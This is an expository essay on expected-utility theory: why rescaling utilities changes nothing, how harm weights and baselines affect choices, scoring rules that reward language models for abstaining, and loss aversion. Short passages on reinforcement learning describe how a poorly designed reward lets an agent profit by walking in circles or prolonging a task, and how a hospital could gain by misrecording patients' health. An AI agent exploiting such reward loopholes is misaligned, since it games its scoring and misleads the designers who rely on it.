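# When weighting harm more than benefit changes what an expected-utility agent does

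## What the numbers in a utility function mean

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what will result. Each possible outcome has a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the option with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, proposed the idea in 1738. Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* that few economists still supported it by the early 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a new foundation. Many people also believe that harm matters more than benefit, so that a doctor, for example, should worry more about killing a patient than about failing to save one. Whether making harms count for more changes what an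 expected-utility agent does depends on what the utility numbers mean.

Suppose two programs recommend treatments by expected score. The first assigns −10 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, while the second assigns 10 if the patient lives and 0 otherwise. The first seems to discourage harm and the second to encourage benefit. If a drug saves the patient with probability 0.7 and an operation does so with probability 0.8, the first program scores the drug at −3 and the operation at −2, and the second scores them at 7 and 8. Both recommend the operation by a margin of one point, and they will agree about every other pair of treatments too.

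### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each; the word is technical and covers surgery as well as tickets. The expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

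In Moscati's example, a ticket has one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece, which has utility 60,000. Otherwise the buyer loses five euros, which has utility −7. The ticket's expected utility is about −1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not begin with such numbers. They began with an agent's preferences among lotteries and asked when those preferences could be described by numbers at all. Four axioms answer the question, here in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives:

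- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise.

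There is also a background assumption that the agent judges a gamble with several stages only by its final odds. Stefánsson lists this as a separate axiom in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*.

Continuity means that an expected-utility agent can weigh a death very heavily against a small gain, but not infinitely. An agent that refused to accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars would violate continuity, and no ordinary utility function would describe it. Many people say they would refuse every such trade, but as the encyclopedia entry observes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

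Independence is more controversial. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) cites a well-known pair of experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people chose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option, so anyone who satisfies independence would choose the $3,000 option both times or the $4,000 option both times. This is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the French economist Maurice Allais. There is a long-running dispute over whether people who violate independence in this way are irrational. The result that follows concerns agents who satisfy all four axioms.

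### The theorem, and why rescaling changes nothing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. They also proved that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation (many authors write "linear"), meaning that any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form au + b, where a and b are constants and a is greater than zero.

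The encyclopedia entry uses three holidays to show where the numbers come from. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and we adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we arbitrarily assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok must be 3/4. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would be 4. Each number in the second set is four times its counterpart in the first, plus one.

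That such a change preserves every choice takes two lines to prove:

1. Σpᵢ(auᵢ + b) = aΣpᵢuᵢ + bΣpᵢ = a·EU + b, because the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Since a > 0, a·EU(L) + b is greater than a·EU(M) + b exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M).

The two hospital programs are the case a = 1 and b = 10. Adding ten to each number in "minus 10 if the patient dies, otherwise zero" gives "zero if the patient dies, otherwise plus 10".

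Changing the utilities can change an agent's choice even if the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose one lottery gives even odds of utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the agent chooses the first. If the 5 becomes 10, the four outcomes keep their ranking, but the second lottery's average rises to 5 and the agent chooses it instead. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because any renumbering that keeps their order is a positive affine transformation, which leaves the agent's choices unchanged. So if the only outcomes are that the patient lives or dies, a designer who sets death at minus 1,000 gets the same choices as with any other number below the utility of survival. The spacing of the numbers can matter only when there are at least three outcomes, with one ranked between the best and the worst.

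### What survives

Two things stay the same under every permitted change. One is the order of the outcomes. The other is the ratio of any two utility differences:

[u(A) − u(B)] / [u(C) − u(D)]

The constant b cancels in each difference and the factor a cancels in the ratio, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. That ratio is a fact about the traveller's preferences, while Amsterdam's utility of 0 comes from the choice of scale.

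The zero point, the sign of a utility and the size of the unit are all conventions. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* develops an analogy with temperature scales. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so the number doubles in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. The sign can also differ between scales, since −5 Celsius is the same temperature as 23 Fahrenheit. But on both scales, the step from 10 to 20 Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

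Whether an option is worth choosing depends on how its expected utility compares with that of the alternatives, not on whether it is positive or negative. If keeping the five euros has utility 0, Moscati's ticket has an expected utility of about −1, so it is a bad buy. Adding 7 to every utility raises the ticket to about 6 and keeping the money to 7. The ticket's expected utility is now positive, but it is still a bad buy because keeping the money has a higher utility.

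The averaging also doesn't weight negative utilities more heavily than positive ones. Replacing every utility u with −u reverses the agent's whole ranking of lotteries, as Goodsell (2025) points out in *Symmetries of Value*.

Setting b to ten adds ten to every utility, which relabels the same outcomes, but giving every patient ten more years of life replaces those outcomes with different ones, and an agent may choose differently among them. The two-line proof covers only relabelling, which Goodsell separates from replacing because writers on decision theory tend to confuse the two.

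### Harm and benefit need a baseline

If the sign of a utility is a convention, an outcome does not count as a harm just because its utility is negative. Otherwise the first hospital program would be avoiding harm and the second would not, even though both make the same decision for every patient.

To call something a harm is to compare it with something else. Let w be an amount of whatever is at stake (money, years of life, welfare), and let r be the baseline, the amount with which one compares the outcome. Then:

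- benefit is the amount by which w exceeds r, or zero if it does not;
- harm is the amount by which w falls short of r, or zero if it does not.

The harm weight, written λ, is the number of units of benefit needed to balance one unit of harm. An agent with harm weight λ values an outcome at

benefit − λ × harm

When λ = 1, gains and losses count equally, and when λ = 2, two extra years of life make up for one lost year.

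The utility function does not specify the baseline r. Suppose a patient may live two, five or eight more years. If the baseline is her current prognosis of five years, then living two years is a harm of three years and living eight is a benefit of three. If the baseline is the two years she would have without treatment, none of the outcomes is a harm. If it is the eight years a healthy person of her age can expect, both two and five years are harms. The agent's utilities for all three outcomes are equally compatible with each of these baselines.

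The same gap appears in Stefánsson's account of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing $100 more than one enjoys gaining it. Theories with loss aversion have to add a status quo and assign utility to changes from it, whereas the standard treatment assigns utility to total wealth.

A baseline can also change over time, as when a patient compares this month with last month, or it can be random. In Koch and colleagues' example, a physician chooses between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. If the patient dies after taking the drug, whether the drug harmed her depends on whether she would have survived the standard treatment, and the physician can know at best the probability of that. A utility that depends only on what happened is the same whether or not the drug harmed her.

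### Two things called "utility"

The definition of λ measured harm in money, years or welfare rather than utility, because "utility" is ambiguous. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this ambiguity for a good deal of confusion in both economics and philosophy. In one sense, a person's utility is a number that represents her preferences, so that one thing has more utility than another if and only if she prefers it. In the other sense, it is her good, or how well her life goes for her. The theorem concerns only the first sense. Broome would stop using "utility" for the second, since "good" and "wellbeing" are already available.

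A choice between one unit of welfare for certain and an even chance of two units or none shows how utility and welfare can differ. If utility measures welfare, up to the choice of zero and unit, the two options are equally good. Broome calls this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis and finds it implausible on its face, since the safe option may well be better. The axioms don't require it. If a person's utility is the square root of her welfare, the sure unit has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.71. She satisfies all four axioms and is averse to risk in her own welfare.

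The economist Kenneth Arrow made the underlying point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. If we square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, we can describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new scale. The original scale is more convenient, but that is no evidence that it measures welfare. Quiggin (2002) recalls in *Expected utility* that Leonard Savage, who extended the theory to agents with only subjective probabilities, similarly warned against confusing the new utility with the older notion that applied to choices without risk.

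John Harsanyi, another economist, held the opposite view, that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their goals and so belong in ethics. Broome thinks this argument depends on the word "utility", though he grants that Harsanyi had a better argument available in his own work. The view that utility only records preferences also faces objections. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that they value money in strict proportion to its amount. One eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses it. If utility only summarises choices, their utility functions must differ, which rules out their own explanation that they value the money alike but feel differently about risk. It would also be odd to recommend an option because it has the highest expected utility if "utility" only described what the person was going to choose anyway. Moscati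 reports no consensus on whether the numbers express how strongly someone desires an outcome.

Weighing a harm to one person against a benefit to another requires a measure of welfare that their choices among lotteries do not provide. Two travellers might rank the three holidays identically, with the same indifference point at 3/4, and so can have the same utility function. Yet the holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

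If we measure harm and benefit in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the harm weight λ equals 1 for every agent who satisfies the axioms, whatever baseline we choose. A gamble with even odds of one unit above the baseline and one unit below it has an expected utility exactly at the baseline, so the agent is indifferent between taking the gamble and staying where it is. One unit of benefit therefore balances one unit of harm. This holds however much the agent dreads losses of money or health, because its utilities already reflect that dread. A harm weight other than 1 can only describe how utility depends on something else, such as money, welfare, or what would have happened to the patient on the other treatment.

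## When a heavier weight on harm cancels out and when it does not

Suppose we count harm and benefit in patients instead of utility, and set the harm weight λ to 2, so that helping two patients makes up for harming one. An agent can hold this view and satisfy all four axioms, but giving harm a weight of 2 in its utility function does not always change what it does.

### Two outcomes

A harm weight does not change the agent's choice when there are only two outcomes, as with the two hospital programs. If a treatment harms the patient with probability p and otherwise leaves her as she is, subtracting λ for harm gives it an expected utility of −λp, and adding λ for the absence of harm gives it λ − λp. The two scores differ by λ for every treatment, so under either score, and for any positive λ, the agent chooses the treatment with the lowest p.

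Exams that count only correct answers have the same structure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. Deducting 100 points for every wrong answer and every blank would not change the best strategy, which is always to guess, because only a guess can turn out to be right. If the examiner wants unsure test-takers to leave a blank, she has to score a wrong answer below a blank, which creates a third outcome.

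### Three outcomes

Let harm, no change and benefit have utilities −2, 0 and 1, so that λ = 2. Adding 2 to each gives 0, 2 and 3, and no outcome has a negative utility. But the step from harm to no change is still twice the step from no change to benefit ((2 − 0)/(3 − 2) = 2), so the agent makes the same choices.

Suppose the agent can either leave a patient alone or give a treatment that helps with probability p and harms with probability 1 − p.

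1. The treatment has expected utility p − λ(1 − p), and leaving the patient alone has utility 0.
2. The agent therefore treats only if p > λ(1 − p).
3. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + λ) > λ, so the agent treats only if p > λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 2, the chance of benefit has to exceed 2/3 for the agent to treat. On the scale without negative numbers, treatment is worth 3p and leaving the patient alone is worth 2, so the threshold is again 2/3. It is 1/2 when λ = 1, 3/4 when λ = 3 and 9/10 when λ = 9. The threshold stays below 1 for any finite λ, so the agent will always accept some risk of harm if the chance of benefit is high enough.

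Many treatments may also have no effect on a patient. The agent then treats if the chance of benefit is more than λ times the chance of harm. When λ = 2, the agent gives a drug that helps 5% of patients, harms 2% and leaves the rest unchanged, although its chance of benefit is far below the 2/3 required when every patient is either helped or harmed.

Examiners use this rule to discourage guessing. A blank is "no change", a right answer is the benefit and a wrong answer is the harm. Kalai and colleagues call a penalty for errors "strategically equivalent" to a reward for abstaining, and there are at least three ways to write the same exam. With λ = 3 they look like this:

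| Scoring | Wrong answer | Blank | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial credit for a blank | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Smaller stakes on both sides | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

Subtracting 0.75 from every entry in the partial-credit row and dividing by 0.25 gives the penalty row. In general, the credit for a blank that matches a penalty of λ is λ/(1 + λ), which is also the threshold for guessing. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the credit because people can see the threshold directly. If a blank earns 0.75, a guess has to be more than 75% likely to be right to do better on average. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the smaller stakes, with 1 − τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − τ, so τ is the threshold.

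Converting between a penalty and a threshold is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists a penalty of 2 points for a confidence threshold of 75%. The paper's own formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

Doctors can also calculate a weight from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* considers a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He must think that missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four.

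A man deciding whether to have a biopsy can have a harm weight, λ, of 1/4 or 4, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is no biopsy, the possible harm is an unnecessary procedure and the possible benefit is catching a cancer. Then λ = 1/4, and he has the biopsy if his risk of cancer exceeds 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If the baseline is having the biopsy, the possible harm is a missed cancer and the possible benefit is avoiding the procedure. Then λ = 4, and he skips the biopsy if his chance of being free of cancer exceeds 80%. These rules are equivalent, so a harm weight above 1 does not by itself show that someone is cautious.

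### Do language models follow the stated weight?

The equivalence between penalties and rewards holds for agents that maximise their expected score. Language models often do not, even when the prompt states the scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models on factual questions. The models abstained on 20%, 24% and 35% of questions on average under three wordings of the same payoffs, all with λ = 3, although the wording should have made no difference. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the 20% rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the harm weight λ from 1 to 9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

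Larger models have done better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 abstained more as the stakes rose, and a small comparison suggested that they performed similarly whether the prompt described a penalty or a credit. But at λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports models that kept answering when the stated penalty for an error far outweighed the reward. So a model's behaviour may reflect a different λ from the one in its prompt.

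Developers can instead use the penalty as a reward during training. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value of λ then sets only one threshold, and that one earlier method trained a separate model for each value.

### Harm as one term among several

Most agents care about more than one thing. Suppose that out of every 100 patients, drug A helps 10 and harms 3, while drug B helps 6 and harms 1. If a hospital scores each drug by the number helped minus λ times the number harmed, A scores higher when λ = 1 (7 to 5), but B scores higher when λ = 3 (3 to 1). They tie at λ = 2, because A helps four more patients than B and harms two more.

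The harm weight λ here is an exchange rate between harm and benefit. If the hospital also subtracts one point for every thousand dollars a drug costs, λ also sets an exchange rate between harm and money. Raising λ from 1 to 3 then triples what the hospital will pay to prevent one harm, from $1,000 to $3,000, but it will still pay only $1,000 to help one more patient.

Multiplying all three coefficients by 3 changes none of these rates, so it changes no choice. Tripling the weight on harm alone has the same effect on choices as cutting the weights on benefit and money to a third, so saying that the agent "cares more about harm" is equivalent to saying that it cares less about benefit and money.

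Medical statisticians use such a rate to compare diagnostic tests. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* defines the net benefit of a test given to n people as

true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where t is the risk at which the patient would want to act. Suppose that for every 100 men, one test finds 20 cancers and raises 40 false alarms, and another finds 16 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. For men who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk, a false alarm costs a quarter as much as finding a cancer is worth. The more sensitive test scores 20 − 10 = 10 per 100 men, and the other scores 16 − 2.5 = 13.5. For men who would act at a 10% risk, a false alarm costs only a ninth as much, and the more sensitive test wins by about 15.6 to 14.9.

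*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls this weight an "exchange rate" and treats it as subjective. It recommends plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable rates. If one test has the highest net benefit at every rate in that range, nobody has to settle on a single rate.

### Equal weights and a baseline the agent cannot affect

When harm and benefit have equal weight, the baseline can drop out altogether. If w is again the amount at stake and r the baseline, then whether w is above or below r,

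benefit − harm = w − r

If r is the same whatever the agent does, subtracting it lowers every option's score by the same amount. The agent would therefore make the same choices if it maximised the expected value of w and ignored harm and benefit.

Suppose a patient can choose between five more years of life for certain and an operation with even odds of two years or nine, an average of 5.5. The two options score 0 and 0.5 against a baseline of five years, and 3 and 3.5 against a baseline of two years, so the operation scores half a year higher with either baseline.

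With unequal weights, part of the baseline stays behind:

benefit − λ × harm = (w − r) − (λ − 1) × harm

If the baseline is five years, the operation has a 50% chance of causing a harm of three years. Setting λ = 2 lowers its score from 0.5 to −1, so the agent chooses the certain five years. If the baseline is two years, neither option can cause harm, so the agent still chooses the operation. Such an agent has a kinked utility function, which is steeper below the baseline than above it.

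The baseline can also be random, provided the agent's choice does not affect it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, note that choosing the treatment with the best average outcome is the same as choosing the one with the largest average improvement over a placebo. They also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action. (Their "harm aversion" is λ − 1, so a harm aversion of zero means equal weights.)

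An example in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias* (Strzalecki 2026) has the same leftover term. An old drug saves 10% of patients and a new one saves 20%. Let q be the share of patients whom the old drug would save and the new one would not. If losing one of these patients counts λ times as much as saving a patient whom only the new drug would save, the new drug's advantage is 10% − (λ − 1)q. When λ = 1, a doctor can choose between the drugs without knowing q. If q is 5%, the advantage is zero at λ = 3, and the doctor prescribes the old drug when λ is higher.

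Even an enormous weight on a harm has no effect on an agent's choices if those choices don't affect whether the harm happens. For example, the man deciding whether to have a biopsy might assign a utility of −1 to an unnecessary biopsy, −4 to a missed cancer, and 0 to the other two outcomes. He would then have the biopsy only if his risk of cancer were above 20%. Subtracting 1,000 from both outcomes in which he has cancer, because cancer is terrible, would not change this threshold, since the biopsy does not affect whether he has cancer. The 1,000 would start to matter if he were also offered a drug that prevented the disease.

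This goes slightly further than the usual rule for such problems. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part I* (2015) observes that adding a constant to all four costs of a yes-or-no classification, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the best decision, so only two numbers are left to choose. If the decision also does not affect the true condition, one can add a separate constant for each condition, which leaves only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error.

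If the agent can affect the baseline, the baseline no longer cancels. Suppose a hospital is rewarded for how much its patients improve between admission and discharge, and its own staff record their health on admission. The hospital can then earn the same reward by making a patient ten points healthier or by recording her as ten points sicker than she was on admission.

A similar condition applies in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of one point for each metre it moves towards an exit and loses a point for each metre it moves away. The total for any route is the starting distance minus the final distance, so the robot earns nothing by walking in circles. If every route ends at the exit, the total is the same for all of them, so the bonus does not change which route is best. If the robot could also stop at a door five metres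 short of the exit, it would earn five points less there, and the bonus could change where it stops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition that whatever remains of the bonus at the end of the task must not depend on what the agent does.

### When the number of people can change

Adding a constant to an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, provided the constant is the same for every outcome. With a group of patients, it is easy to add a number that looks constant but varies between outcomes. In a group of N patients, the number unharmed is N minus the number harmed. Adding one point per patient unharmed therefore gives a score N points higher than subtracting one point per patient harmed. If N is the same for every outcome, the two scoring rules lead to the same choices.

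Now suppose a clinic can run a small programme that harms 1 of its 10 patients or a large one that harms 5 of its 100. With the penalty, the programmes score −1 and −5, so the clinic chooses the small one. With the reward, they score 9 and 95, so it chooses the large one. The choice changes because replacing the penalty with the reward raises the small programme's score by 10 points and the large one's by 100.

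Both rules lead to odd choices when the clinic has more options. The penalty makes it best to treat nobody, because that harms nobody and scores 0. With the reward, a programme that harms 100 of 200 patients scores 100 and beats the one that harms 5 of 100. Multiplying either score by a larger λ does not help, because it leaves the order of the programmes unchanged.

The clinic could score the share of patients instead of the number. The share harmed and the share unharmed always add up to one, so penalising the first gives the same ranking as rewarding the second again. The large programme ranks first either way, because it harms 5% of patients instead of 10%. But a clinic could then improve its score by turning away the patients who are most at risk.

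In reinforcement learning, the length of a task can play the same role as the number of people. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching an exit. A route of 10 steps scores −10 and a route of 20 scores −20, so the shorter route is better. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the routes score 10 and 20, and the longer route is better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that adding a constant to every step's reward can change which behaviour is best unless all routes from a given state have the same length.

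This causes trouble when designers infer a reward function from people's judgements about which of two clips of behaviour is better. If the clips are equally long, a constant added to every step raises both totals by the same amount, so designers cannot learn from the judgements what the constant should be. Yet the constant can determine whether the agent does best to finish the task or keep going, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). One remedy is to treat the end of the task as a state the agent never leaves, with zero reward at each further step.

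### A test for a proposed weight

To check whether a new harm weight would change an agent's choices:

1. List every outcome that the available options could lead to, with its utility before and after the change.
2. Remove anything the agent cannot influence, such as the badness of having cancer when the only decision is about a biopsy.
3. Take two outcomes whose utilities differ and find the a and b that turn their old utilities into the new ones. If a is positive and the same a and b work for every other outcome, the change is only notation.
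4. If they do not, calculate which option has the highest expected utility before and after the change. It may still be the same one: a drug that helps more patients than its rivals and harms fewer is best at any positive λ.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two scoring rules that both give a language model 1 point for a correct answer and deduct 1 for a wrong one. "I don't know" earns 0 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second. The second rule is not a rescaling of the first, because keeping the scores for right and wrong answers the same requires a = 1 and b = 0, which would leave "I don't know" at 0. Although the penalty for errors is unchanged, the step down from "I don't know" to a wrong answer grows from 1 to 1.4, and the step up to a right answer shrinks from 1 to 0.6. This raises λ from 1 to 7/3 and the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 70%. A model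 that maximised its expected score would stop giving answers it was 60% sure of but keep giving those it was 90% sure of.

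## A kink at a fixed reference point

With λ = 2 and a baseline of five years, the patient turned down the risky operation and chose five certain years, although the operation would have given her half a year more on average. A patient who simply disliked risk might do the same. When the baseline is a fixed amount, as it is here, weighting harm more heavily than benefit is a form of risk aversion.

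Let x be the amount of money the agent ends up with and r a fixed reference point. The kinked utility function is

u(x) = x − r, if x is at or above r

u(x) = λ(x − r), if x is below r

Its slope is λ below r and 1 above. If λ is greater than 1, the slope falls once, at r, and never rises, so the function is concave. The agent satisfies all four axioms, because every agent that maximises the expectation of a utility function does. It is also risk averse, which takes three steps to prove:

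1. When λ > 1, u(x) is never greater than x − r and never greater than λ(x − r), whichever side of r the amount x is on.
2. Take any lottery and call its average amount m. By step 1, the lottery's expected utility is at most m − r and at most λ(m − r).
3. The utility of receiving m for certain equals the smaller of those two numbers, so the agent never prefers the lottery to its average.

If λ is between 0 and 1, the inequalities reverse and the agent seeks risk. Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, uses essentially the same function and observes that all the classical results about expected utility hold as long as r stays fixed.

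We can describe such an agent without mentioning losses. Suppose a bank charges its customers one euro for every euro they are overdrawn. A customer who wants only to maximize their average balance after charges makes the same choices as an agent with r = 0 and λ = 2.

### The same gamble at three levels of wealth

Suppose λ = 2 and the agent can take an even chance of winning or losing 10. How much it dislikes the gamble depends on how far its wealth is from r.

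| Wealth before the gamble | Utility of refusing | Expected utility of the gamble | Shortfall | Prize needed to risk losing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| r + 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| r + 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

At r, winning raises the agent's utility by 10 and losing lowers it by 20. At r + 5, the first half of the loss lowers utility by 5 and the second half by 10, so losing lowers it by 15 in total. At r + 50, both outcomes are above r, where the function is a straight line, so the agent is indifferent. The agent is also indifferent at r − 50, because every euro counts double there, whether won or lost.

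The risk premium, which is the most money the agent would give up to avoid the gamble, follows a slightly different pattern. It equals the gamble's average minus the sure amount that the agent finds equally good. At r the premium is 2.50, since a sure loss of 2.50 also has a utility of −5. At r + 5 the shortfall in utility is only half as large, but the premium is still 2.50 because the agent would be paying with money above r, which counts for half as much as money below it. The premium peaks at about 3.33, when the agent starts 3.33 above r, and is zero when the agent starts 10 or more away from r in either direction.

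### Smooth curves and kinks

Most of the utility functions that economists use bend gradually. Pratt (2013), in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, a reprint of an article from 1964, related the risk premium to the amount of bending, and Arrow developed the same measure:

A(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w)

Here u′(w) is the slope of the utility function at wealth w, and u″(w) is the rate at which the slope changes. Replacing u with au + b multiplies both by a, which cancels in their ratio, so the Arrow–Pratt measure stays the same.

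The link to the premium comes from approximating the utility function near w. Let e be the result of a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ².

1. For small e, u(w + e) is about u(w) + e·u′(w) + ½e²·u″(w).
2. Averaging over the gamble removes the middle term, so the expected utility is about u(w) + ½σ²·u″(w).
3. Paying a small sure amount π instead leaves the agent with about u(w) − π·u′(w).
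4. The two are equal when π is about ½σ²·A(w).

An even chance of winning or losing s has variance s², so doubling the stake quadruples the premium. This approximation fails at a kink, where the utility function has no single slope. There the gamble has an expected utility of −(λ − 1)s/2, the same as a sure loss of (λ − 1)s/(2λ). With λ = 2, the premium is a quarter of the stake for a stake of any size. The table compares this premium with that of an agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of 1,000, for whom A(w) is 1/1,000.

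| Even chance of winning or losing | Premium with logarithmic utility | Premium at a kink with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 5.01 | 25 |

Segal and Spivak (1990) named the two patterns in *First order versus second order risk aversion*. Risk aversion is second-order if the premium for a small gamble is proportional to the variance, and first-order if it is proportional to the standard deviation, which for these gambles equals the stake.

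The two agents behave differently when a gamble is slightly favourable. Suppose each has an even chance of winning 1.5 times the stake or losing the stake. The agent with logarithmic utility accepts as long as the stake is below a third of its wealth. The agent at the kink refuses even if the stake is one cent, because it needs a prize of twice the stake. Epstein and Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, mention insurance as a place to look for this behaviour. When insurers charge a little more than the average claim, a buyer with second-order risk aversion leaves a small part of the risk uninsured, whereas one with first-order risk aversion may buy a policy with no deductible.

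Epstein and Zin wanted to explain why American shares returned almost 7% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while debt returned only 0.8%. National consumption varies so little from year to year that an agent with a plausible smooth utility function would hardly mind the risk of holding shares. A kinked utility function does not help much, because it produces first-order risk aversion only at a kink. An increasing concave function can have more than one kink, but almost every level of wealth lies away from them, and a small enough gamble there does not reach the nearest one. Epstein and Zin therefore gave up the independence axiom and used a theory in which bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities, which puts a kink at every level of wealth. Their model could produce a gap of 1.6 percentage points between shares and safe debt, an improvement but still far short of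 the actual gap of about six.

### Prospect theory's kink

The best-known kink belongs to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose, without claiming that they should choose this way. Its value function applies to a change y from the reference point, and the usual form is

v(y) = y^α, for a gain

v(y) = −k(−y)^α, for a loss

The number k is the loss-aversion coefficient. If α = 1, this is the kinked utility function and k is the harm weight λ. If α is below 1, the curve flattens in both directions, so it is concave for gains but convex for losses. Someone with this curve prefers an even chance of losing 100 to a sure loss of 50, which an agent with the kinked function never does. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, so a person who follows it can violate independence even when the reference point is fixed.

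For years researchers took k to be 2.25 and α to be 0.88. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace the 2.25 to a 1992 experiment in which 25 graduate students chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. With these values, and ignoring decision weights, a person needs a prize of about 2.5 euros for each euro she might lose at even odds, so λ measured in money is about 2.5.

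The published version of that work, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combines 607 estimates from 150 articles and reports a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. The estimates use several definitions of loss aversion, and a smaller analysis that refitted a single model to the raw data of 17 articles gave only 1.31. People also vary a great deal around the average. Wang and Camerer (2024) surveyed representative samples totaling 3,000 Americans and found that around half were "loss tolerant", accepting gambles that included a possible loss and would lose money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found 70–90% of participants to be loss averse.

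Estimates of the curvature vary too. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates of prospect theory's other parameters. Their averages correspond to an α of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, both well below 0.88. The best predictor of a study's result was the method used to elicit choices. That is awkward for a theory whose parameters describe people's preferences, and it is a reason not to treat a λ of 2 as a constant of human nature.

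### Rabin's calibration theorem

Many people would refuse an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100, and would still refuse if they were somewhat richer or poorer. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this modest caution has absurd consequences if it comes from a concave utility function of total wealth.

One kink with λ = 2 makes the agent cautious only near one level of wealth. To make it cautious elsewhere, we could add another kink every 100 euros. But each kink halves the slope of its utility function, so after ten of them an extra euro is worth about a thousandth of what it was worth at the start, and hardly any prize could make up for a large loss.

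Rabin's theorem extends this to every concave utility function, smooth or kinked. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short proof for smooth functions, which assumes that the agent refuses the bet whenever its wealth w is above 100:

1. Because the agent refuses, winning 110 would add no more utility than losing 100 would take away.
2. The slope falls as wealth rises. Winning 110 therefore adds at least 110 × u′(w + 110), and losing 100 takes away at most 100 × u′(w − 100). It follows that u′(w + 110) is at most 10/11 of u′(w − 100).
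3. Those two levels of wealth are 210 apart, and the agent refuses the bet at every level. So each additional 210 of wealth cuts the slope to at most 10/11 of what it was.
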